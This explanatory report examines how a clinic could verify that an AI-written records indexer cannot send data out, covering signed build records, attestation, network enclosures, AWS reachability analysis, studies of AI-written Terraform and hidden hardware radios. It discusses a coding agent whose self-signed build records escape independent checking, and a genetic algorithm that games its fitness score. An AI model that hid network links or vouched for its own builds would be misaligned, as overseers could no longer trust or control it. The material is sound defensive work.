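A signed build record can substitute for rebuilding the program and takes less work. The service that compiles the program records the hashes of the source code and packages, the compiler version, the build commands and the hash of the finished file, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service made the record and that nobody has changed it since. *No Snake Oil* names in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA as systems that provide such attestation.

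A complete record would have exposed the newer image package, because its hash would not match the one the auditor wrote down. But a signature shows only who made a statement, so the clinic still has to trust that the build service was honest and that nobody had broken into it or stolen its key. If the coding agent runs the build and also holds the key, the record is just another report from the agent. An independent firm can rebuild the program and sign its own record, which gives the clinic a second one to compare.

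### Remote attestation

A build record doesn't show which file the clinic's computer later runs, but remote attestation is meant to. While the computer starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it. A security chip keeps a record of these hashes that later software can add to but not rewrite. A second computer then sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the recorded hashes, so the first computer can't reuse an old answer. The second computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

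The clinic would have to trust the chip, its manufacturer and the first piece of software to run, which nothing measures. It would also have to make sure the measurements include the indexing program, because a basic setup may cover only the operating system. The measurements describe the software as it was when it loaded, so they would not change if a malicious scan later took control of the program in memory.

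Attestation normally takes place over a network, which the clinic's fifth clause rules out. For one office computer, a technician can do a simpler check by starting it from a trusted disk and computing the hashes of the installed files directly. The computer's own operating system should not compute the hashes, because altered software could report the expected hash for a file it has changed. Wheeler gives similar advice about reading source code from a suspect machine.

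### Later updates

Each update replaces checked files with unchecked ones. The clinic should turn off automatic updates and treat every new version as a new delivery, with its own list of hashes. Comparing this list with the previous one shows which packages have changed, so the auditor can concentrate on those and on how the rest of the program uses them. Wheeler likewise recommends repeating diverse double-compiling for every compiler release, or at least from time to time.

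Refusing all updates would keep the running software identical to the software that was checked, but it would leave every known fault unfixed. Those faults matter less on a computer without a network, but a malicious scan could still exploit one in the image package. The clinic could install security fixes after an audit of the changed packages and postpone updates that only add features.

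## Withholding network access and checking that it is withheld

The clinic can avoid much of the rechecking after each update by running the program in an enclosure, a restricted environment with no network access. The image package's update check can then stay in place, because it will fail to connect.

### Two different claims

The claim that a program never tries to connect to a network is about the program, while the claim that it could not connect if it tried is about the enclosure it runs in. To state both claims exactly, let *E*[*P*] be a program *P* running inside an enclosure *E*, and let NoExit be the set of traces in which no data leave the computer over a network.

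- **Never tries:** Traces(*S*) ⊆ NoNet
- **Could not connect:** for every program *P*, Traces(*E*[*P*]) ⊆ NoExit

The claim about the enclosure covers every possible program, so it doesn't depend on the details of the clinic's own program, *S*. An expert can check the claim by examining a few settings and deciding whether to trust the software that enforces them, without reading the agent's code or any of the 40 packages. The result also stays valid when a package changes. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because nobody has to work out what a particular program does.

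Neither claim implies the other. An enclosure keeps the records in the building, but a program with the update check still breaks the clinic's first clause, because failed connection attempts count as network events. The clinic has some reason to want both claims, since somebody could later copy the program to a computer without an enclosure.

### Four kinds of enclosure

| Enclosure | What prevents a connection | What the clinic has to trust |
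|---|---|---|
| Linux network namespace without an outside interface | The program has its own set of network interfaces, and none leads out of the computer | The Linux kernel, and the settings that limit which files and programs it can reach |
| System-call filter | The kernel refuses the program's requests to use the network | The kernel, and the filter's list of calls |
| WebAssembly module | The program can call only the functions that its host supplies | The WebAssembly runtime and those functions |
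| Machine without a network adapter | The computer has nothing to send with | The list of the machine's parts, and everyone who can plug something in |

A new network namespace contains only a loopback interface, which carries traffic that stays inside the namespace. The program can open a socket, but there is no interface through which it can send a packet to another computer. An administrator could undo this by adding an interface, and so might a program with administrator rights. The namespace also leaves two indirect routes open. The program may be able to send a request to the mail program through a socket that appears as a file on the disk. It may also be able to write to a network drive that the computer has already connected, in which case Linux sends the data. The clinic therefore has to restrict which folders the program can access.

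With a system-call filter, the kernel checks each request the program makes against a list. The program can't remove the filter, and any program it starts inherits it. The filter can check the number of each call and simple arguments, but not text such as a file path, so it can't distinguish a file on the internal disk from one on a network drive. A list of forbidden calls can also easily be incomplete. A filter that forbids only the usual calls for opening sockets and connecting wouldn't block io_uring, a newer Linux feature that lets a program queue up work, including network connections, without making those calls. A list of permitted calls is safer, because the kernel then refuses any call that was overlooked.

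WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module can compute in its own memory and call the outside functions listed in its file, but it can't make system calls itself. The listed functions serve as the effectful interface from the worked proof, but here the runtime enforces that interface, so nobody has to prove that the program can't bypass it. Go programs can compile to WebAssembly, but any C library in the packages has to compile to it as well, and text recognition would probably run more slowly.

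Removing the network adapter is the only one of the four methods that doesn't rely on software. Even a malicious scan that took control of the operating system would have no way to send data, provided the machine has no network hardware that the design doesn't show.

The first two methods rely on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no proof like the one for seL4. Checking the enclosure instead of the program therefore still means trusting a large amount of code. But many people use and examine the same kernel, while only the clinic has a reason to examine its own program. Combining a namespace with a filter helps if one of them is misconfigured, but a kernel fault could defeat both. Combining a namespace with a missing adapter gives better protection, because the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

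### The clinic's program in a namespace

To put the indexing program in a network namespace, the clinic's technician could:

1. create an account for the program without administrator rights;
2. start the program in a new network namespace that has only the loopback interface;
3. let it see only its own files, the scan folder and the index folder, all on the internal disk, and let it write only to the index folder;
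4. make sure that the software that starts it doesn't hand it a connection that is already open.

On day thirty, the image package tries to look up its publisher's address and gets an error. If the package is badly written, the error might stop the whole program, so the technician should move the clock forward thirty days and check that indexing still works.

The enclosure also needs a test. The technician can write a small program that tries every method the clinic's second clause lists for reaching another computer. Every attempt should succeed outside the enclosure, which shows that the program works, and fail inside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes test machines that the company and its partner believed had no internet access, but that a misconfiguration had left connected.

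The enclosure doesn't control what other programs do with the files that the indexing program writes. The office backup is one example, and a web browser could also leak data. If the indexing program saves its search results as a web page, a package could insert a picture whose web address contains a patient's name. When a nurse opens the page in a browser outside the enclosure, the browser requests the picture and sends the name to whoever owns the address.

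The clinic could require results in plain text or have staff open them only inside the enclosure. A namespace alone doesn't satisfy the fifth clause, which calls for a computer with no route to any other computer. On a computer that meets that clause, neither the browser nor the backup program could send anything.

### Finding a path through a cloud network

Suppose the clinic joins a hospital group that runs its software on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The machines are virtual, and the network between them is defined by settings, so nobody can check it by looking for a cable. The indexing machine needs some connection to receive the scans, so the requirement narrows to the rule that nothing may travel from that machine to the internet.

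The settings that matter most are routes, which determine where packets go, and firewall rules, which determine which packets may pass. Settings that look harmless alone can combine to open a path. Sending test packets can't rule this out, because there are too many possible packets to try. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes a packet by its protocol, its source and destination addresses, and its source and destination ports (numbers that identify services on a computer). These take up 104 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, different packets.

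Reachability analysis treats these details as unknowns and turns each setting into a logical constraint on them. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints, then either finds a packet that can get through or shows that none exists.

Suppose a network has three machines, called Intake, Index and Relay. Intake, at address 10.0.1.6, receives scans and passes them to Index, at 10.0.1.5, which sends back a list of the scans it has finished. Relay forwards web traffic to the internet so that Intake can download security fixes. The administrator meant to let only Intake use Relay, but wrote the firewall rule to allow every address from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255.

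Let src and dst be the packet's source and destination addresses, and let port be its destination port. Encrypted web traffic usually uses port 443.

| Step | A packet can take it only if |
|---|---|
| Index → Intake | src = 10.0.1.5 and dst = 10.0.1.6 |
| Index → Relay | src = 10.0.1.5, 10.0.1.0 ≤ src ≤ 10.0.1.255, and port = 443 |
| Intake → Relay | src = 10.0.1.6, 10.0.1.0 ≤ src ≤ 10.0.1.255, and port = 443 |
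| Relay → internet | dst is outside the group's network, and port = 443 |

The question is whether any packet can get from Index to the internet. The solver finds one:

src = 10.0.1.5, dst = 203.0.113.7, port = 443, by the path Index → Relay → internet

The address 10.0.1.5 is within the faulty rule's range, so Relay accepts the packet and forwards it. A tester who tried only port 80, the port for unencrypted web traffic, would have seen the packet fail and might have concluded that Index had no outbound network access.

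The administrator corrects the rule so that Relay accepts only packets with src = 10.0.1.6. Two paths could still lead from Index to the internet, one directly through Relay and one through Intake and then Relay. On both, the packet has to leave Index with src = 10.0.1.5 and enter Relay with src = 10.0.1.6. No packet can have both source addresses, so the constraints have no solution and no path exists. (A real relay usually replaces the source address with its own. Amazon's tools handle this by giving the packet a fresh set of unknowns after each such step.)

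This result covers single packets, but Index can still send its list of finished scans to Intake. If that list contained patient data, a program on Intake could put the data in a new packet, with Intake's own address, and send it out through Relay. To catch this, the analyst has to ask about chains of machines. Backes and colleagues define such chains for SSH, a common way of logging in to another computer. One machine can reach another if it can connect to it directly or through a series of machines in between. A similar rule for the toy network would be:

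- *a* can pass data to *b* if *a* can send packets to *b*;
- *a* can pass data to *b* if *a* can pass data to some machine *c*, and *c* can pass data to *b*.

Under this rule, the corrected network still fails because Index can pass data to Intake, which can pass data to the internet. The hospital group would have to close one of those links or check the software on Intake.

### Amazon's tools and their limits

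Tiros, the tool that Backes and colleagues describe, has checked AWS customers' networks since 2018. To answer a question about a customer's network, it combines a general description of how AWS network components behave with a snapshot of that customer's settings. One version of the general description has more than 240 rules. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses a system built on Tiros to check new network designs before it deploys them. The system looks for paths through which an attacker could take data out, which is close to what the hospital group needs.

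One of the solvers in Tiros took a median of 1.39 seconds per snapshot, and at most 2.6 seconds, on 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018. It could usually list every open path from the internet in artificial networks of 100,000 machines. But it took almost an hour on one artificial network of only 10,000 machines, because it had to solve a separate problem for each of a vast number of paths. A second solver, which works differently, finished that network in 81 seconds.

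VPC Reachability Analyzer, which AWS has offered since 2020, uses Tiros to check whether a customer's chosen source can reach a chosen destination. If no path exists, it tries to identify the settings that block one. In *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, Bayless, Backes and colleagues ran this analysis on 1,000 real queries with no path. It produced a complete blocked path for 63.2% of them, and in 60% of those only one setting blocked the path. Many of these customers were presumably trying to get a connection working, so their networks may not resemble deliberately isolated ones. Even so, the hospital group could use the same output to learn how many mistakes it would take to connect its records to the internet. If one would be enough, it may want to add a second barrier.

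Bayless and colleagues state that Tiros will find any path that exists, provided that the network uses only features that the model supports. That condition matters a great deal when the desired answer is "no path". AWS's *Reachability Analyzer*, the user guide, lists several gaps:

- The tool analyses only IPv4 addresses, the older kind. If Index also has an IPv6 address, it might reach the internet that way.
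- It doesn't report connections created by traffic mirroring, which copies a machine's packets to another destination.
- It doesn't support some firewall rules, such as lists of permitted website names. It adds a message to the result when it meets one.
- It sends no packets, so it can't detect a network that behaves differently from its settings.

Software on the machines can also create paths that the settings don't show. In a question on an AWS help forum, *Why Ping works but Reachability Analyzer does not for StrongSwan and VPN*, a customer described a private link built with strongSwan, a program running on one of the machines. Test packets got through, but the analyser didn't work for that path. The settings it reads contain nothing about how strongSwan is set up.

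Reachability Analyzer shows the shortest path between two chosen points, so the hospital group would have to repeat the analysis for every possible exit. Network Access Analyzer, a related tool, suits a ban better because it produces findings for paths that match a scope the customer defines, such as any path from Index to any internet gateway (AWS, *How Network Access Analyzer works*, 2026).

Blocking every route from Index doesn't protect records that the group keeps in cloud storage, because anyone with permission can fetch them over the web. Zelkova, another Amazon tool, analyses the access policies that grant this permission. It translates questions such as "Does this policy allow public access?" into logic for a solver. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) explain in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that "public" includes any policy that admits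 more than a set number of internet addresses. A policy that admits a few strangers could therefore count as "not public", even though the hospital group would object to it.

If the solvers run out of time, the analysis treats the storage as public. This may lock out people who should have access, but it doesn't expose any records. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports about a billion calls a day to cvc5, one of the solvers, across all of Amazon's uses.

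### When an AI writes the configuration

The hospital group might also ask a coding agent to set up its network. The agent would normally write infrastructure as code, which consists of text files that a tool such as Terraform uses to create the machines, networks and storage. Any access the files permit takes effect as soon as somebody applies them.

Most of the studies below count warnings about AI-written files from scanners, which are programs that compare each file with a list of rules. A warning may mean that a database is open to the whole internet, or only that the file doesn't turn on logging. None of the studies measures how often the files expose something the operator wanted to keep private.

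Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had 12 model configurations write files for 100 tasks, then ran three scanners on those files and on 634 written by people. Among files of similar size, the AI-written ones had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many warnings per resource (a machine, storage area or other item that the file creates). The ratio was highest, at 4.9, for files that create a single resource. It fell to 1.4 for files that create twenty or more, where the difference was not statistically significant. Shaw points out that short files are the ones people are least likely to review carefully.

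Of the 100 tasks, 52 explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a machine with a public address and an open login port. A warning about one of those files shows that the model followed its instructions. The 33 tasks that asked for protection, such as a private storage area, are closer to the hospital group's case. On those tasks, the AI-written files had about 2.4 times as many warnings per resource as the human baseline, or 3.4 times when an independent auditor sorted the tasks. About 12% of all the warnings were classed as networking, but the true share may be higher because 70% fitted none of the named categories. The human files came from public collections that include reference examples, which may be tidier than everyday work.

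Asking for security helps, but the effect varies with the model and the scanner. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 tasks with three levels of instruction. The most detailed level named the scanners' own rules. The table shows how many files from the three commercial models passed a scanner called Trivy:

| Model | Files compared | No security instructions | General instructions | Detailed instructions |
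|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 4 | 102 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 141 | 2 | 51 | 24 |

GPT-5.4 did worse with detailed instructions because it added encrypted logs and other components in ways that Trivy penalised. Checkov, a stricter scanner, passed none of the files that these models wrote without security instructions. When the models had detailed instructions, it passed 31 of the 134 files from Claude Opus 4 and two from each of the other models. A file fails Checkov if it breaks any rule, so these low pass rates don't mean that nearly every file exposed data. But a group that relied on Trivy alone would have accepted most of the Claude Opus 4 files that Checkov rejected.

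Evidence from real projects is less one-sided. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports that 9.8% of people's proposed changes to infrastructure broadened somebody's permissions. For coding agents the figure was 9.5% or 14.2%, depending on the group of changes. Some of the tasks surely required broader permissions.

A scanner might well miss the faulty rule in the toy network. The rule looks safe because it admits only private addresses on a single port, and the fault appears only when somebody checks whether Index is in that range. Language models can get the same kind of question wrong. According to *NetInspector* (2026), many of their missed conflicts with isolation rules occurred because the models guessed from the wording which machines belonged to a group. *NetInspector* makes the model look up the actual members before it gives a verdict.

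Running the network can expose further faults. In *TopoIntent* (2026), an AI system turned security requirements into a network design, ran the design in an emulator and used the results to correct it. The share of policy tests with the right outcome rose from 78% to 88%, because the emulation revealed problems that a check of the design's structure had missed. A 12% failure rate is still too high for a network that must prevent patient records from leaving it. The hospital group should run a reachability analysis on the agent's configuration before applying it, and again on the live network after every change, since an administrator can alter a firewall rule without touching the agent's files.

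## Network links that the design does not show

Taking out the network adapter disconnects the clinic's computer only if nothing else in the machine can do the adapter's job. A technician would normally confirm this from the design, using the parts list and circuit diagram. But a machine can contain parts its design leaves out, and a listed part can do things nobody intended. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe a circuit board whose ordinary transistors picked up radio signals, although its design included no radio.

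### The evolved radio

Layzell, an engineer, wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted an oscillator without any. He used a genetic algorithm to search for one.

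A genetic algorithm starts with a set of random candidates, tests each one and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then combines and slightly alters the candidates, favouring those with high scores, and tests the results the same way. Layzell's candidates were lists of switch settings for a special circuit board. The board held ten transistors, and about 1,500 electronic switches could connect them in any combination, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* by Bird, Layzell and colleagues. A computer could set all the switches in under a millisecond, so the algorithm tested each candidate as a real circuit rather than in simulation.

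Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time, showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell cautiously concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

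The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so the tiny voltages that radio waves produced in the tracks didn't drain away. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose and stayed high when someone held a hand near the board, then fell if that person was connected to earth.

### Why the scoring rule rewarded a radio

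The equipment measured each circuit's output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. Let *a* be the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency in hertz (cycles per second), and *f*min and *f*max the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The fitness was:

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|), if *f* is above 60

*a*, otherwise

The constant *k* converts frequency to voltage. Since 25 kHz corresponds to 3 volts, *k* is 0.00012. The fraction *f*min / *f*max is 1 for a perfectly steady frequency and close to 0 for an erratic one. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. The 60-hertz limit kept the 50-hertz hum of the British mains supply from counting as oscillation.

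Layzell included *a* to get the search started. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring rarely creates, so almost every early candidate would have scored nothing without *a*. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise.

With some invented measurements, and *a* in volts, the formula gives these scores:

| Circuit | *a* | *f* | *f*min / *f*max | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
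| No output | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Amplifies erratic noise | 0.03 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Amplifies a radio signal that is steady for 2 milliseconds | 0.03 | 20,000 | 0.9 | 2.19 |
| Oscillates on target | 0.1 | 25,000 | 1 | 3.10 |

An amplifier scores higher than a silent circuit, so the algorithm tends to keep it. If the amplifier then picks up a radio signal that stays steady for 2 milliseconds, it earns most of the score of a real oscillator, because the formula does not take the signal's source into account. Layzell could have prevented this by testing every candidate inside a metal box that blocks radio waves, but few people would think of that before seeing a circuit turn into a receiver.

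### Circuits that depended on other equipment

In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. Current had been flowing to earth through the oscilloscope, which made it part of the circuit. One of these circuits worked in simulation when he replaced the oscilloscope with a resistor.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits apparently still reacted to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage. After the computer set the switches again, the oscillators worked whether the iron was on or off, but they failed if it set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspect that the oscillators needed some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced.

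Adrian Thompson had found something similar in 1996, using a field-programmable gate array, a chip that users can rewire electronically. His genetic algorithm produced a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without the clock or timer that designers would normally include. The circuit relied on loops of connections and on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the small, unintended storage of charge in wires and components. It made use of the range of voltages in the transistors that form the chip's logic gates, which designers treat as outputting only 0 or 1.

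### What a proof about these circuits would cover

An inspector with the full list of switch settings for the evolved radio might try to prove that no outside signal could affect its output. In the usual circuit model, an open switch is a gap, a copper track only joins two points, and signals enter only through the inputs. The proof might well succeed because the model contains no aerial, but the real circuit would still respond to computers across the room.

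A proof or an inspection covers only the interactions in its model. The usual model left out the radio signals, the path through the oscilloscope and the disturbances from the soldering iron, so a proof based on it could be free of errors and still give the wrong answer about the circuit. In the earlier notation, the circuit *S* had traces that the model *M* lacked. The premise that the surroundings match the proof's assumptions was also false.

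A more detailed model might not have been enough. Bird and Layzell simulated a working oscillator, including all the parasitic capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulation did not oscillate. When they replaced the real circuit's transistors with others of the same type, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. They admit that they have found it difficult to establish exactly how these circuits work.

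### How far the example applies

The evolved radio came from an unusual process in which the algorithm tested real hardware, could connect the parts in any way, and scored only the output. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensor. Gordon Pask made it in 1958 by passing electric current through a metal solution and rewarding useful behaviour with more current, until the iron threads that grew in the solution could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

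The evolved radio was also only a receiver, and there is no sign that it extracted any information from the signals. A similar circuit in the clinic's computer couldn't send patient records. A two-way link would need a transmitter, a way to encode data and someone listening, so it is very unlikely to arise by accident.

Working computers give off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and software can deliberately vary some of these to send data to a nearby receiver. An indexing program written by a coding agent could therefore create a link even though the agent doesn't rewire the computer.

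### Three ways a machine can have a hidden link

An inspector who is looking for network links may face any of three situations:

| Situation | Example | What the design shows | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared link | A Wi-Fi card that nobody removed | The link | Read the design |
| Undeclared component | A mobile-phone radio missing from the parts list | Nothing | Compare the machine with the design |
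| Unintended effect | Copper tracks that act as an aerial | The parts, but not the effect | Measure how the machine behaves |

An undeclared component can sometimes be identified from the parts list. For example, a single chip can contain both a processor and a radio, and the list may give only its model number. Readers will then miss the radio unless they look up the chip.

### Inspecting the machine

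Suppose the clinic buys a computer that the supplier says has no network hardware. The technician can start by opening the case, checking each chip on the board against the parts list, and looking up its model number. The technician can also look for aerials, which may be a thin wire leading to the edge of the case or a zigzag strip of copper on the board. This finds oversights, such as an unlisted Bluetooth chip, but it relies on the chips being labelled accurately.

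An X-ray image can show parts beneath metal covers, inside sealed modules and between the layers of a board. It is most useful when the inspector can compare it with an image of a trusted machine of the same model, because the comparison shows any extra parts. X-ray images don't easily show what the circuits within a chip do, so an inspector could still miss a radio that shares a chip with the processor.

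A laboratory can also measure the radio waves that the computer emits. This works best in a shielded room, where metal walls keep out signals from phone masts and nearby offices. The inspector should switch the computer on and have it index some scans, because a radio that is off emits nothing. A one-day test would miss a transmitter that sends nothing for its first thirty days, just as it would miss the image package's update check.

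A hidden mobile-phone radio might stay silent for the whole test in the shielded room, because such a radio normally listens for a network before it transmits, and the walls block every network. To prompt it to transmit, the laboratory can imitate a phone mast with a small transmitter inside the room.

None of this would reliably detect an unintended receiver like the evolved radio, which need not transmit. The laboratory could instead run the machine inside and outside the shielded room and compare its behaviour. The evolved radio would have lost its signal once the room blocked radio waves from the other computers, but a machine that reacts to radio waves only occasionally might behave the same in both places.

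Each result applies only to the machine the laboratory examined, because a manufacturer can change a part between batches and hardware has no equivalent of a file's hash to confirm that two machines are identical. The most thorough method, opening the chips and examining them under a microscope, destroys the machine the clinic wanted to use. For a clinic, a forgotten Wi-Fi or Bluetooth chip is far more likely than a planted transmitter, so comparing the machine's parts with the parts list is probably the most useful check.

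### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission faced the same problem when it wrote version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG 2.0), which it adopted in February 2021. Voting systems must meet these guidelines to be federally certified, and most states use them in some form. Version 2.0 is still the latest approved version, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) by ES&S, a voting machine maker.

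The guidelines prohibit wireless connections and connections to outside networks. A certified system may not even transmit unofficial results from counties where geography makes other methods difficult. But the guidelines allow wireless hardware inside the machine, as long as it can't operate.

The Election Assistance Commission's *Dispelling Misinformation about VVSG 2.0* gives two reasons for not banning wireless hardware from voting systems. The first is that commercial components without it are becoming harder to find, and custom ones could cost much more. The second is that laboratories would have to confirm that the hardware was absent. They might need to look inside commercial components, and the commission saw no practical way to do this without relying solely on the manufacturers' documentation. It added that such components sometimes contain undocumented hardware that the manufacturer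 neither advertises nor enables.

The commission therefore chose a requirement that laboratories could test. It describes a machine that has a physical power switch for its wireless unit and lacks drivers, the software an operating system needs to use the unit. The manufacturer has to submit parts lists, assembly drawings, circuit diagrams and documentation that the wireless chips are off. The commission can revoke a system's certification if somebody enables the wireless function.

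The Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.1* breaks many requirements into specific, testable conditions, two of which bear on hidden links. The manufacturer's diagrams must show all network communications, and the machine's radio emissions must stay within federal limits. The diagrams show only what the manufacturer put in them. The emission limits exist mainly to prevent interference with other equipment, so a machine with a switched-off radio could easily pass.

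Laboratories also run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the machine. Free Speech For People (2023), a campaign group, objects that these tests are not part of VVSG 2.0, that their results are not public, and that a system can be certified even if the tests reveal severe weaknesses.

Some technologists and former election officials argued that wireless hardware is a risk even when it is off, according to StateScoop's *Ohio takes tougher line on election tech wireless connectivity*. Ohio then prohibited wireless capabilities in its election equipment altogether. The stricter rule gives attackers less to exploit, but the state still has to find out whether a sealed component contains a radio.

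According to NIST's *Test Assertions for VVSG 1.0 Section 7.7.2* (2015), the previous guidelines required a voting system that provided wireless communication to come with a method for determining that the capability existed. This rule helps with declared radios, but an inspector who doesn't know about a radio has no reason to apply it.

In addition to banning wireless, VVSG 2.0 requires a record that voters can check, typically on paper, so that officials can detect a change to the electronic result. The clinic has no comparable safeguard against a leak.

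### Solar inverters

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid. The experts had been taking equipment apart to look for security problems. According to the article, which The Watch republished, the devices could let someone bypass the firewalls that utility companies use to block direct communication with China.

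The article relied on two unnamed people. They did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters the experts had examined. Only one of them said that some Chinese batteries also contained undocumented devices, including mobile-phone radios. The Department of Energy did not confirm the discovery, but said that manufacturers often failed to disclose what their products could do and that the undisclosed functions might not be intended maliciously. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo".

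According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link between the American inverters and a separate find in Denmark that had at first seemed to support the report. The group said the Danish case did not involve the solar sector.

The department's own analysis, dated 20 January 2026, went to energy companies and was not made public. Nichola Groom reported for Reuters that the department had inspected about 30 inverters and found no definitive evidence of deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two differed from their official documentation, but the department judged the differences unintentional and harmless.

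These findings support part of the original report, because the documentation for some inverters was wrong, but they don't support the suggestion that somebody had planted the devices. The claim about batteries remains open, since the analysis covered inverters. According to DW, nobody is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

Thirty inverters are also a small sample. If they were a random selection from all Chinese-made inverters in the country, and none contained a malicious device, the 95% upper bound would be

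1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so up to about 9.5% of the whole group could still contain one. The published accounts don't explain how the department chose the inverters, so even this bound may not apply.

The department also explained how documentation can mislead without any deception. As pv magazine reports, the documents for a finished inverter often list only the communication features that are switched on, so they may omit a radio that the manufacturer left switched off. The department recommends that owners check which communication methods their equipment has and disable those they don't need.

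Examining a single machine can give a clearer answer. The testing company Kiwa PI Berlin examined one Chinese inverter from a project in Spain and concluded that it could communicate only by cable, according to a summary in Menéame's *No se encuentran pruebas definitivas de dispositivos ocultos en los inversores solares*. The inverter's owner can then concentrate on restricting access to its ports.

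In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment that generally can't receive new authorisation. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* reports that this came months after the Department of Energy had found no evidence of malicious devices. The ban is therefore not evidence that such devices existed. The government justified it partly by arguing that the country lacked a secure supply of inverters.

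In August, the regulator limited the ban to inverters that work in parallel with the grid, but broadened the definition of a communication link. The definition now covers any inverter "designed, equipped, or configured to accept" a communication component, even if the component isn't there, according to Mondaq's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). Under such a rule, the clinic's computer would fail if it had an empty slot for a Wi-Fi card. An inspector can find an empty slot much more easily than a radio hidden inside a chip.

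### When an AI designs the hardware

Engineers already use AI to design circuits. In work published in late 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University used deep learning to lay out the metal structures in high-frequency radio chips. Many of the layouts look like random patterns of small squares, and people can't readily tell how they work by looking at them.

A technician can often recognise a conventional aerial by its shape, but not one that looks like random squares. To identify that kind, the laboratory would have to simulate the structure or measure which frequencies it responds to.

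An AI that designs circuits in simulation is less likely to produce something like the evolved radio. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmers put in. If the simulation includes no computers giving off radio waves, a circuit can't score higher by receiving them. The finished chip could still pick up signals by accident, but the search would not have favoured designs that did. An AI that tests its designs on real hardware and keeps whichever score best lacks this protection.

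AI can also write hardware code, the text from which other tools produce a digital circuit. Formal tools can check this code in much the same way as they check programs. Suppose an AI designs a chip with a built-in transmitter that must always stay off, and the code contains these lines:

```
if (reset)           transmit <= 0;
else if (test_mode)  transmit <= 1;
```

The chip carries out these lines at every clock tick, and if neither condition holds, `transmit` keeps its value. The requirement is that `transmit` equals 0 in every state the chip can reach after a reset. It is 0 immediately after the reset, and it stays 0 at each later tick unless `test_mode` is 1. If the design fixes `test_mode` at 0, the tool can prove the requirement. If `test_mode` is connected to an outside pin, the tool reports a counterexample in which someone applies a voltage to the pin and the transmitter turns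 on.

A digital circuit has a finite number of states, so a tool can in principle determine whether it meets a stated requirement, although checking a large chip may take too long. The requirement must also be correct, and Shashank's tests on hardware designs showed that checks written by AI can miss violations.

Such a proof treats every signal as 0 or 1. It can't show that a copper track won't act as an aerial, because the hardware code doesn't describe the copper tracks. The operator can reduce the risk by requiring conventional design rules, which would have forbidden both the loops and the timing mechanism in Thompson's circuit. Bird and Layzell note that such constraints make circuits easier to understand but rule out some unusual solutions. A clinic that only wants to index its records doesn't need an unusual solution, so it can reject any design that breaks the rules.
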